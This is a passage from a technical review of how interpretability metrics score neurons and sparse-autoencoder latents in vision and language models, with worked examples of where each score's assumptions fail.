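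One of the experiments resembles the forced-choice task. Participants saw three sets of ten image patches, two from one neuron's top 20 patches and one from another's, and had to find the odd set out. They were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A rule that paired the two sets with the highest computed similarity was right more than 97% of the time.

The 85.6% accuracy comes from 59 of 108 completed questionnaires. Dreyer and colleagues discarded questionnaires with an accuracy below 55%, and those whose confidence and similarity ratings weren't related as expected. Removing low scorers raises the average, so the accuracy of all participants was almost certainly lower. Zimmermann and colleagues largely avoided this bias by filtering participants by their answers to separate, obvious trials.

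To test clarity, they asked participants which of two sets of patches had the clearer theme. In one version, one set came from a single neuron and the other from ten different neurons. The mixed set is a useful control for people seeing themes where there are none, like the random sentences in the BERT experiment. However, it can't show whether a neuron's theme is clearer than that of a random direction, because ten patches from unrelated neurons have no direction in common. Both experiments also used only top-activating patches, so the dog-and-car unit would have looked perfectly clear.

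A small 2026 study shows that ratings depend strongly on the images used. Zhou and colleagues, who described the tennis-ball unit, compared ways of generating images for a unit. They chose 100 latents at random from those with high activations and produced four images of each with three methods. Four people and two language models described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was on a scale from 1 to 4, without being told which method had produced the images.

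| Method | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, which optimises an image directly | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer, which optimises the prompt of an image generator | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS, their own method, which steers an image generator by the latent's activation | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The latents were the same in every row, yet people's average rating rose by one point, a third of the scale, when the display method changed. A latent's rating therefore depends on how it was displayed as well as what it responds to, so ratings from studies with different displays aren't comparable.

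Agreement between raters is harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues converted the written descriptions into vectors with CLIP and computed their variance, giving more weight to descriptions with higher clarity ratings. The variance was 0.25 for their own method, 0.26 for DiffExplainer and 0.29 for MACO. These differences are small, and variance in CLIP's space doesn't measure how often two raters named the same concept. Both language models rated EnergyDPS highest, as people did, but Gemini rated MACO well above DiffExplainer, while people and GPT-5.4 rated the two about equally. Replacing people with a single language model could therefore change the ranking of the methods below first place.

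## Automatic scores based on the similarity of activating inputs

Testing units with human participants is slow and expensive, so researchers want scores that a computer can calculate by itself. One family of scores assumes that if a unit responds to a single concept, the inputs that activate it should resemble one another. These scores don't require concept labels or a written description of the unit, but their quality is limited by how well they measure resemblance.

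### An index from five images

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an early version for image networks, the *interpretability index*. It is the average similarity between the *M* = 5 images that activate a unit most:

II = (1/*M*) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

Dividing by *M* instead of the number of pairs changes only the scale. They tried three kinds of similarity. One compares the average colours of two images, another checks whether they have the same class label, and the third, LPIPS, compares the activations the images produce in an image classifier.

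They simulated a participant in the forced-choice task from the previous section to test whether LPIPS matches human judgement. Their program compared both query photographs with the nine strongly activating references and chose the query with the closest match. For a ResNet-50, its choices agreed moderately with people's in two early layers (an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance) but less well in later layers, so they applied the index only to an early layer. The result supports the index only indirectly, because they tested the simulated participant and not the index itself.

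### The Machine Interpretability Score

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) use the simulated participant's success rate as the score. Their *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS) estimates how often a person would choose correctly. For each unit, they take the 200 images that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least. In each set, the 180 most extreme images serve as references and the other 20 as queries. This gives 20 tasks, each with nine references and one query from each set.

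Let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating references in a task, and *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the corresponding queries. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compare each query with each reference using DreamSim. This measure is the cosine similarity of two images' representations in several vision networks, which its developers fine-tuned on people's judgements of similarity.
2. Average over each set of references to get *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) and *s*(*q*, *E*⁻).
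3. Calculate how much more the query resembles the strongly activating side: Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻).
4. Turn the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly:

   *p* = σ(α[Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)]), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The MIS is the average of *p* over the 20 tasks. The only fitted number is α, which Zimmermann and colleagues chose to match the range of human scores, using 5% of the units that people had already tested.

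They report α = 0.16, but this doesn't fit the formula as printed. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so *p* could never exceed 0.66, yet some units score 0.99. The value makes sense if the formula divides by α instead. Suppose *q*⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while *q*⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. The difference is then 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, and *p* = σ(0.4/0.16), or about 0.92.

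The dog-and-car unit's score depends heavily on the size of the probe dataset. In the original 10,000 images, the unit fires on exactly 200, so these are the top 200. The references would mix dogs and cars, the 20 images without a theme would become the queries, and the score would probably be close to 0.5. In a million images with the same proportions, 12,000 dogs would activate the unit at 2.0, so all 200 top images would show dogs. The cars would then have no influence on the score, which would be high.

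### Agreement with people

Zimmermann and colleagues first compared the MIS with the human data from the earlier study of nine models and found a correlation of 0.98 across models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 14 data points include two of the models several times, under different test conditions. People's accuracy varied little between models but fell sharply with harder queries, so the correlation probably largely reflects the difference between easy and hard tasks. LPIPS and a similar measure, DISTS, also gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 across models.

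Comparing individual units is a harder test. LPIPS reached a correlation of only about 0.5 and DISTS 0.7, while DreamSim reached 0.80. Each unit's human accuracy comes from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect score could not reach a correlation of 1. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated repeated sets of answers and estimated a ceiling of 0.82. It would therefore be almost impossible to show with the existing data that another score is better than DreamSim.

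They also made predictions before collecting any answers. They selected 42 untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with the highest scores, averaging 0.99, and 42 with the lowest, averaging about 0.6. They then gave the forced-choice task to 236 new participants. People did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and significantly worse on the low-scoring units. The correlation was 0.85, although leaving out the middle of the range tends to raise a correlation.

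This is good evidence that the MIS can replace people in the forced-choice task, but it also means the score has all of that task's limitations.

### The trend over 835 models

The MIS takes so little compute that it can be applied to whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models, which took less than an hour per model on average on one graphics processor. They estimate that the same study with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

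Average MIS per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet, from 2014, scoring highest. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower average MIS (a correlation of about −0.5). The human study of nine models had found that better classifiers were no more interpretable, and this much larger sample suggests that they are less interpretable.

The loss is modest and not inevitable. GoogLeNet classifies 69.2% of images correctly and averages 0.908, while one version of ResNet-50 reaches 81.2% and still averages 0.901. Among the models with the best trade-offs, one with 88.1% accuracy averages 0.864. Much of the variation between models comes from their lowest-scoring units. In the models with the most uneven scores, a separate group of units scores just above 0.5, where the images provide almost no information about the unit.

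A similar pattern appeared while a single ResNet-50 was training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined over the other 99 passes as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks first learn simple, easily recognised detectors for colours and shapes, and later replace them with more complex ones. Example images from units with large drops fit this explanation, but they did not test it further. The untrained network also scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour, so a score above 0.5 does not show that training has produced a concept.

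The trend relies on DreamSim tracking human judgement equally well in all 835 models, but people have tested only nine of them. If units in more accurate networks respond to more abstract things that people can recognise but DreamSim doesn't capture, the units' scores would fall even if people found them no harder to interpret.

Some of the study's other trends are weaker than their headline figures. For example, wider layers tended to score higher. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between width and score was 0.94 after averaging the layers into five groups by width, but only 0.26 across individual layers.

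### Weighting every image by its activation

A fixed number of top images suits some units better than others, because one unit may fire on ten images and another on thousands. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid choosing a number. Their *MonoSemanticity score* (MS) uses every image and gives more weight to those that activate the unit strongly. They first rescale the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1:

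*ã*ₙ = (*a*ₙ − min *a*) / (max *a* − min *a*)

They then take the cosine similarity *s*ₙₘ of every pair of images, using the vectors that another network, DINOv2, computes for them. The score is the average similarity, weighted by the product of the two activations:

MS = Σₙ﹤ₘ *ã*ₙ *ã*ₘ *s*ₙₘ / Σₙ﹤ₘ *ã*ₙ *ã*ₘ

The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead divides by the number of pairs. With that formula, a unit that fires on 1% of images could score at most about 0.0001, so the formula can't have produced the scores near 1 that the preprint reports.

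For the dog-and-car unit, the rescaled activations are 1 for dogs, 0.5 for cars and 0.25 for the scattered images. Suppose that two images of the same class have a similarity of 0.6 and all other pairs have 0. The weights are then distributed as follows:

| Pairs | Share of total weight | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | 60% | 0.6 |
| Two cars | 4% | 0.6 |
| A dog and a car | 30% | 0 |
| Pairs with a scattered image | 6% | 0 |

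The unit scores 0.38, compared with 0.60 for a unit that fires only on dogs. The cars lower the score, but they would lower it further, to 0.27, if every firing were weighted equally. If cars activated the unit at 0.2 instead of 1.0, the unit would score 0.50, and its response to cars would be easy to miss.

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions and 71 participants, the majority of three answers agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 56.6%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The overall figure is based on all gaps from 0 to 0.9 being equally common.

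The workers saw only images that strongly activated each unit. Their answers support the claim that DINOv2's similarities match people's impressions, but they don't test the weighting of weaker activations.

### Why dense neurons score so low

Pach and colleagues used the score to compare neurons in CLIP with SAE latents trained on the same layers. In every layer, the best neuron scored 0.01. When the SAE had no more latents than the layer had neurons, its best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. When it had 64 times as many latents, its best latent scored 1.00.

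Part of this gap comes from how often a unit is active. These neurons have no activation function, so their rescaled activations are well above zero for most images. Suppose that 1% of images show dogs, with the same similarities as before. A latent that outputs 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else scores 0.6. A neuron with a rescaled activation of 1 for dogs and 0.5 for nearly everything else has the same top images. But pairs of dogs carry 0.04% of the weight in its score, which is about 0.0002, close to the average similarity of random images.

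The best score in a layer is also a poor summary, because a larger SAE has more chances to produce an extreme value and a latent that fires only on two nearly identical photographs can score 1.00. The scores of all latents are more informative. At equal width, about 90% of latents scored higher than the neurons, though this comparison also favours sparse units. In SAEs with more than four times as many latents as neurons, scores were lower overall.

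SAEs show smaller gains on the MIS, which always uses 200 images from each end of the range. In one GoogLeNet layer, where the original units averaged 0.91, Zimmermann and colleagues found no strong benefit from SAEs. In a ResNet-50 layer that averaged 0.85, SAEs with ten times as many units reached 0.92. Neither network is CLIP, so these results don't directly contradict those of Pach and colleagues, but they suggest that some of the apparent improvement comes from the choice of score.

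### A score without an outside similarity model

The MonoSemanticity score also depends on the network that supplies the similarities. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* found an average cosine similarity between images of 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP, whose vectors tend to point in similar directions (*anisotropy*). A score of 0.5 therefore means almost nothing with CLIP, but would be high with DINOv3. Subtracting the average similarity of random pairs would remove much of this difference.

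The paper's own solution, the *Tversky Monosemanticity Score*, compares images by the SAE latents that they activate. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average over the training data. Let *B*ₙ be the set of active latents for image *n*. The similarity of two images is

*T*(*n*, *m*) = |*B*ₙ ∩ *B*ₘ| / (|*B*ₙ ∩ *B*ₘ| + α|*B*ₙ \ *B*ₘ| + β|*B*ₘ \ *B*ₙ|)

where *B*ₙ \ *B*ₘ contains the latents active only on image *n*, and α and β are weights. With both weights set to 1, as in the paper, this is the IoU of the two sets. A latent's score is the average of *T* over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which it is active.

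All active images count equally, however weakly they activate the latent. For the dog-and-car unit, the average activation is 0.031, so all 200 firings would count. Dog-and-car pairs would make up 36% of all pairs, compared with 30% of the weight in the MonoSemanticity score.

The MonoSemanticity and Tversky scores agree best when the similarities come from a network with little anisotropy. Across 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3, their correlation over latents ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and mostly exceeded 0.75. For CLIP it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The paper also shows cases where the Tversky score seems better. One latent responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3 for both, and slightly higher for the second, more mixed latent. The Tversky score was 0.12 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

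Comparisons between SAEs need more care, because the score depends on how many latents are active at once. Two images that activate the latent under test always have at least that latent in common. If exactly ten latents are active on each image, the similarity can't fall below 1/19 (0.053). With 64 active latents, the minimum is 1/127 (0.008). The paper finds higher scores for one type of SAE when only ten latents are active, and some of that advantage may come from the higher minimum.

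The paper's test of practical value has the same problem. The paper trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, deleted the latents that mattered most for a class, and measured the loss of accuracy. SAEs with higher average scores lost more accuracy after a single deletion, with correlations of 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. The MonoSemanticity score's correlation was slightly lower for CLIP (0.72) and higher for the other two. But SAEs with fewer active latents tended both to score higher and to lose more accuracy, so sparsity may explain much of these correlations.

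### When appearance and concept disagree

Similarity is a reasonable stand-in for a shared concept when instances of a concept look alike and different concepts look different. Neither condition always holds. Suppose one unit responds to damage of any kind, such as cracked screens, torn clothes and collapsed houses, and these pictures have an average similarity of 0.1. Another responds equally to lemons and tennis balls, with a similarity of 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between them. With many images of each kind, the MonoSemanticity scores would be:

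| Unit | Concepts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | One | 0.60 |
| Lemons and tennis balls | Two | 0.55 |
| Dog-and-car unit | Two | 0.38 |
| Damage | One | 0.10 |

The damage unit is monosemantic but has the lowest score, while the lemon-and-ball unit scores almost the same as a pure dog unit. "Small yellow-green round things" may be a single concept, but the score can't show whether it is, because it contains no information about where one concept ends and another begins.

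All these scores compare whole images, so they could also be low for a unit that responds to a small object, such as a wristwatch, if the object appears in offices, on beaches and at weddings. Cropping each image to the region that activates the unit would help. The problem is harder to fix for units that respond to abstract concepts such as damage, because two pictures of damage may have no visible part in common.

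The Tversky score could do better on damage if the SAE has other latents that respond to repairs, accidents or debris, but it could do worse because cracked screens and collapsed houses mostly activate different latents.

### Shared blind spots

The networks that measure similarity are often closely related to the networks under study, so the score can miss mistakes that the two share. Suppose both networks rely heavily on texture and hardly distinguish a leopard from a leopard-print sofa. A unit that responds to leopards and leopard-print sofas would then receive a high score, because the similarity network also treats them as nearly the same.

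DreamSim's training on human judgements should reduce this risk, and the close agreement with people suggests that such cases aren't common among the units tested. But Zimmermann and colleagues show four units that people found harder than the MIS predicted and four that they found easier. Pach and colleagues judged CLIP with DINOv2, which is a sensible precaution because the two models learned from different tasks, though the models' mistakes may still overlap.

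The Tversky score lacks this protection because it measures similarity using the latents of the SAE under test. If an SAE fails to separate dogs from cars and several of its latents respond to both, pictures of dogs and cars will activate many of the same latents, and each of those latents will raise the others' scores. The paper recommends checking how much the images' vectors in the original network vary, which would expose the problem only if that network separates dogs from cars.

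### What optimising a score would reward

Zimmermann and colleagues hope to find a version of the MIS that researchers can use as a training objective. As training objectives, all of these scores would favour units with narrow, visually uniform triggers. A latent that fires only on five nearly identical photographs of a koala would score higher than one that detects koalas reliably in every setting, because none of the scores penalises a unit for missing instances of its concept. The MIS would also reward a network for making each unit's 400 most extreme images visually consistent, without constraining the unit's response to any others.

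Pach and colleagues found that SAEs with fewer active latents had higher scores overall, but the share of variance they reconstructed fell from 74.9% with 50 active latents per image to 31.3% with one. An SAE with a single active latent does little more than sort images into groups, and groups of similar images score highly. Klindt and colleagues similarly found that directions from K-means, a standard method for grouping similar data points, scored higher on their index than neurons or SAE latents. Some of that advantage may arise because the index is higher when activating inputs are similar.

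In the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues tracked, the average MIS peaked after the first pass through the data, so stopping there would have given the highest score but a less accurate model. They warn that models could score very well on the metric while their workings remain hard to understand, and that mistaking a high score for transparency could be a safety risk. Testing the trained units with people and with a different similarity model would reveal some of these failures, provided neither had influenced the training.

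## Scoring a written explanation by what it predicts

Similarity scores can show that a unit's inputs belong together, but they don't put into words what the inputs have in common. Another family of automatic scores starts from a written description of the unit. It has three steps:

1. A language model, the *explainer*, reads inputs that activate the unit and writes a short description of what they share.
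2. A second model, the *predictor*, reads the description and some new inputs, and predicts how the unit responds to them.
3. The match between the predicted and actual responses is the score.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this pipeline, with GPT-4 in both roles. In its test, called *simulation*, the predictor estimates an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between estimated and true activations, pooled over all tokens in the test texts.

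OpenAI applied the method to every neuron in GPT-2 and acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) recomputed the scores of 400 neurons from the largest version of GPT-2 and reports an average of only 0.16. OpenAI was able to raise the scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanations, by using a more capable explainer, or by training the explained network with a different activation function.

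Simulation is expensive because the predictor has to estimate a number for every token. Paulo and co-workers therefore proposed two cheaper tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In *detection*, the predictor sees a whole text and judges whether any part of it activates the unit. In *fuzzing*, it sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Both produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers can score by *balanced accuracy*:

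½ × (share of activating items accepted + share of non-activating items rejected)

Guessing gives 0.5.

EleutherAI, the research group that developed these two tests, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a test can show this only if some of its texts contain "stop" in other contexts, and random texts rarely do.

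### How the test items change the score

Suppose a predictor recognises dogs and cars perfectly and receives the description "dogs" for the dog-and-car unit. In the first three rows of the table, the test consists of 100 images that activate the unit and 100 random images that don't. The last row uses the whole probe dataset.

| Activating images in the test | Correlation, "dogs" | Balanced accuracy, "dogs" | Balanced accuracy, "dogs or cars" |
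|---|---|---|---|
| The top 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 100 at random | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 100 spread evenly over the three activation levels | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| All 200, with all 9,800 inactive images | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

"Dogs" scores slightly higher than "dogs or cars" on top images, but clearly lower on a random sample of firings. The correlation for "dogs" also falls by about half between the second row and the last, because the whole dataset contains all 380 dogs that don't activate the unit, while 100 inactive images include only about four of them.

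Using only top images or only random ones is worse than using both. The top 100 images all have an activation of 2.0 and all show dogs, so neither the activations nor the predictions vary, and the correlation is undefined. In a random sample of 20 images, there is a two-in-three chance that the unit fires on none of them.

Zhang and Wang give the extreme example of a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, so a predictor given a description that mentions only Socrates will always answer "does not fire", and the description will seem perfectly accurate. Bills and colleagues mixed top-activating texts with random ones, which ensures that the test contains some firings but leaves weaker firings underrepresented.

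### An audit of confident explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audits GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons in two ways. The first treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. This requires high specificity and sensitivity, whereas a simulation score can be high without either if the test favours strong activations. The second treats the explanation as a causal claim that intervening on the neuron should change how the network handles the concept.

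Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The error rates are the more direct evidence against the explanations, although few short phrases could meet the "all and only" standard. The causal result counts against the claim that a neuron *represents* a concept, but it doesn't refute a description only of when the neuron fires.

Huang and colleagues also question whether natural language is a good medium for such explanations and whether single neurons are the right thing to explain.

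### Three reasons for a low score

A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the predictor is weak, or that no short description fits the unit. Changing the description, the predictor, or the unit while holding the other two fixed helps to distinguish these causes.

If a new description raises the score for the same unit and predictor, the old description was inadequate. OpenAI raised the scores of GPT-2's neurons by revising their explanations, so poor explanations were part of the reason for the low scores. An explanation can also be poor despite a high score, as with the low-sensitivity latents described earlier.

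To test how much the predictor affects the score, Chen gave other models GPT-4's explanations for the 400 neurons and the same test texts. Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to fixed answers instead of writing text, averaged 0.197, compared with GPT-4's 0.160. An open model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.125. Only the predictor changed, so these differences came from the predictors. But all three averages are low, so a weak predictor is probably not the only reason for the low scores.

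One can test whether the unit itself is at fault by leaving out the description. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) does this with *intruder detection*, in which a judge sees four texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

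Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents of a small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. The rank correlation between their scores and a language model's scores for the same latents was 0.83. A better description would probably not help much for the latents near 20%, because even people who saw examples directly could not recognise the pattern.

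Intruder detection shows that a unit's inputs at one activation level have something in common, but it doesn't show that they have the same thing in common at every level. The dog-and-car unit would score about 89%, because each set of examples would usually be all dogs or all cars. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a variant in which all five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different tenth of its activation range. If a latent only marks whether one concept is present, the judge should do no better than chance. The judge, a language model, found a weak example among strong ones up to 51% of the time, but almost never did better than chance when most of the examples were weak. This suggests that many latents respond to something different, or at least less recognisable, when they fire weakly.

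### Image units and a longer chain of models

Applying simulation to images through captions adds another possible source of error. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted simulation to SAEs trained on vision models. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. For each latent, a language model read the captions and activations of five top-activating images and inferred a concept. The same model then predicted each square's activation in five other top-activating images and five random ones.

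They scored SAEs of three types, trained on three vision models with three image collections, 27 combinations in all:

| Type of SAE | Share of latents active | Range of average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 50% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations | About 20% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time | 0.8% | 0.28–0.43 |

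Scores didn't rise steadily with sparsity, since the standard SAEs had the densest activations but scored higher than the TopK ones. The scores also didn't correlate strongly with the MonoSemanticity score or any other standard metric in the study.

Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could come from the captioner, the language model or the latent. With one SAE, scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on the language model. Shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry information about the latents. But a latent that tracks a fine texture will score badly if the captioner calls the texture "a brown surface".

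The comparison with people is encouraging but small. Participants explained and simulated two latents, one for branches and one for water. Their scores correlated at 0.62 with the language model's across the survey images, but the 95% interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model scored higher than the average participant on both latents.

### Several descriptions for one unit

If a unit has several unrelated triggers, a single short description will either omit some of them or become vague. Two recent methods produce several descriptions for each unit instead.

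*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, groups them into five clusters by similarity, and has a language model describe each cluster. A *polysemanticity score* measures how similar the five descriptions are, and low similarity indicates a polysemantic unit. For one GPT-2 neuron that OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic", the descriptions covered quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

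PRISM tests descriptions in the same way as CoSy, but with generated texts instead of generated images. The AUCs for GPT-2 neurons were:

| Descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM descriptions of other units, assigned at random | 0.65 | 0.52 |

PRISM's main comparison is between the best of its five descriptions of a unit, which scored 0.85, and the single explanation from Bills and colleagues' method, which scored 0.64. This comparison is uneven because PRISM had five attempts and the older method had one. On average, a PRISM description was about as good as one of the older explanations. The best of five descriptions of the wrong units scored 0.65, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is fairer evidence for PRISM. It shows that the best description usually captures something about its own unit.

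PRISM's scores for SAE latents were much lower, averaging 0.51 and 0.43 in two models. The paper takes this as a sign that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than latents. However, CoSy's AUC formula penalises units that are usually inactive, which may explain why one average is below chance (0.5).

PRISM can also miss triggers outside the top 1%. For the dog-and-car unit, the top 1% of images would be 100 dogs, and the five clusters would group them by breed or pose. The clusters' descriptions would be similar, so the unit would look monosemantic.

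*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does not fix the number of descriptions in advance. One language model writes a broad explanation from top-activating texts, and another splits it into separate conditions. An algorithm groups similar conditions, and a language model then revises one description per group for up to five rounds, using the description's simulation score as a guide. The paper found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the studied layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models from other families. Revision raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.33 to 0.39.

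These gains are more evidence that first-draft descriptions are often at fault. They don't show that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one, because the baseline, the same method without revision, also had several. The sample was also limited to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer.

The number of meanings given for a neuron is the number of descriptions the method produced, not the number of unrelated concepts the neuron responds to. For one neuron, the meanings are the name of the town Rolla, towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of any towns. A reader would probably call these one concept described at three levels of detail.

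### Scores on untrained networks

A description can predict a unit's activations well even if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | Difference from the trained model |
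|---|---|
| Trained | None |
| Randomised | Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Randomised except embeddings | As above, but with the trained vectors for input and output tokens |
| Initial | The weights before training |
| Control | Trained weights, but each input token becomes a new random vector every time it occurs |

The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions and kept 32 active per token. Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain them, and used the same model as the predictor in fuzzing.

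In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap between random and trained networks, but their networks had only one layer.

A random network still converts a given word into similar vectors each time it occurs, so an SAE can find a latent for that word. The description "fires on the word 'walking'" is then both easy to write and correct. To check whether latents were of this kind, Heap and colleagues computed the *token entropy* of each latent,

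*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the share of the latent's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token *t*. The entropy is zero for a latent that fires on a single token. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract things. In the randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

The experiment shows that an SAE can get a high average score without having found concepts the network learned. It doesn't refute the individual descriptions, because a latent in a random network may really respond to one word. It also doesn't show that latents in trained networks are artefacts. Two SAEs can have the same average score for different reasons, and the entropy results suggest that these did. The scores aren't arbitrary, because in the control they fall to chance when words have no consistent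 representation.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomised networks and using some measure of abstractness. They caution that token entropy does not directly measure abstractness. A latent that fires on many unrelated tokens would have high entropy without being abstract.

### Scoring well without the description

Chen found that the test items can reveal the answer. Chen examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 small. Each activating example is a window of 17 tokens cut around the strongest activation, so the peak is in the middle in 91.3% of them. The software almost always marks the middle token in activating examples and almost never in non-activating ones. It also marks more tokens in non-activating examples, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9.

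| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer "yes" if the middle token is marked | 0.979 |
| Use only the number of marked tokens | 0.969 |
| Language models that read the description | 0.838 |

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software and had to infer which version produced them. If the marks in non-activating examples were in random positions instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880. The result for the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions.

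The best possible balanced accuracy for a rule that uses only the marks is

½ × (1 + *TV*)

where *TV*, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups of examples give to any set of mark patterns. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, *TV* is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing. Marking non-activating examples with patterns copied from activating ones would achieve this, though Chen didn't build such a test.

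Simulation has a related weakness. A predictor can beat GPT-4's score by knowing which texts activate a neuron, without knowing which words do. OpenAI's data list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts and none elsewhere scores 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it couldn't have used the rule. Chen recommends reporting separately how well a predictor ranks tokens within each text.

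The evidence that the language models used these shortcuts is weaker. Only 16 examples per model could distinguish following the middle-token rule from reading the description, and the models rarely followed the rule on them. Chen also tested Jev on 49 latents with ordinary text, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. Jev's simulation score averaged 0.331 on this text and 0.478 on Neuronpedia's examples, though the two sets also differed in length and composition. Shuffling the descriptions between latents lowered the score on ordinary text to 0.013, so Jev was clearly using them. The latents ranked similarly on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.73.

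A fuzzing score of 0.84 on such items is weak evidence for a description, because a rule that ignores the description scores higher. Chen didn't find that the shortcuts misrank latents, but the ranking test covered only one SAE and one predictor and might have missed a partial reordering.

### Ranking weak, medium and strong activations

Yes-or-no tests also don't measure how strongly a unit fires. Zhang and Wang's alternative, *Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation* (DAME), uses one example each of low, medium and high activation. Given the description, a language model ranks the three by expected activation. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct, and random guessing gives 1/6, or about 17%.

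On 80 synthetic units, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped the medium and high activations, DAME scored the correct description higher every time. Predicting activations on a fixed scale did so for 67 units. Yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22, which is unsurprising because the unit fires on the same inputs under both descriptions.

DAME also separates latents by *dominance*, their average share of the total activation on an input. Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The difference is small, but it persisted with longer descriptions, with latents matched by how often they fire, and with different language models. The difference varied by type of SAE. In one type, scores rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant, while two other types showed no significant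 difference.

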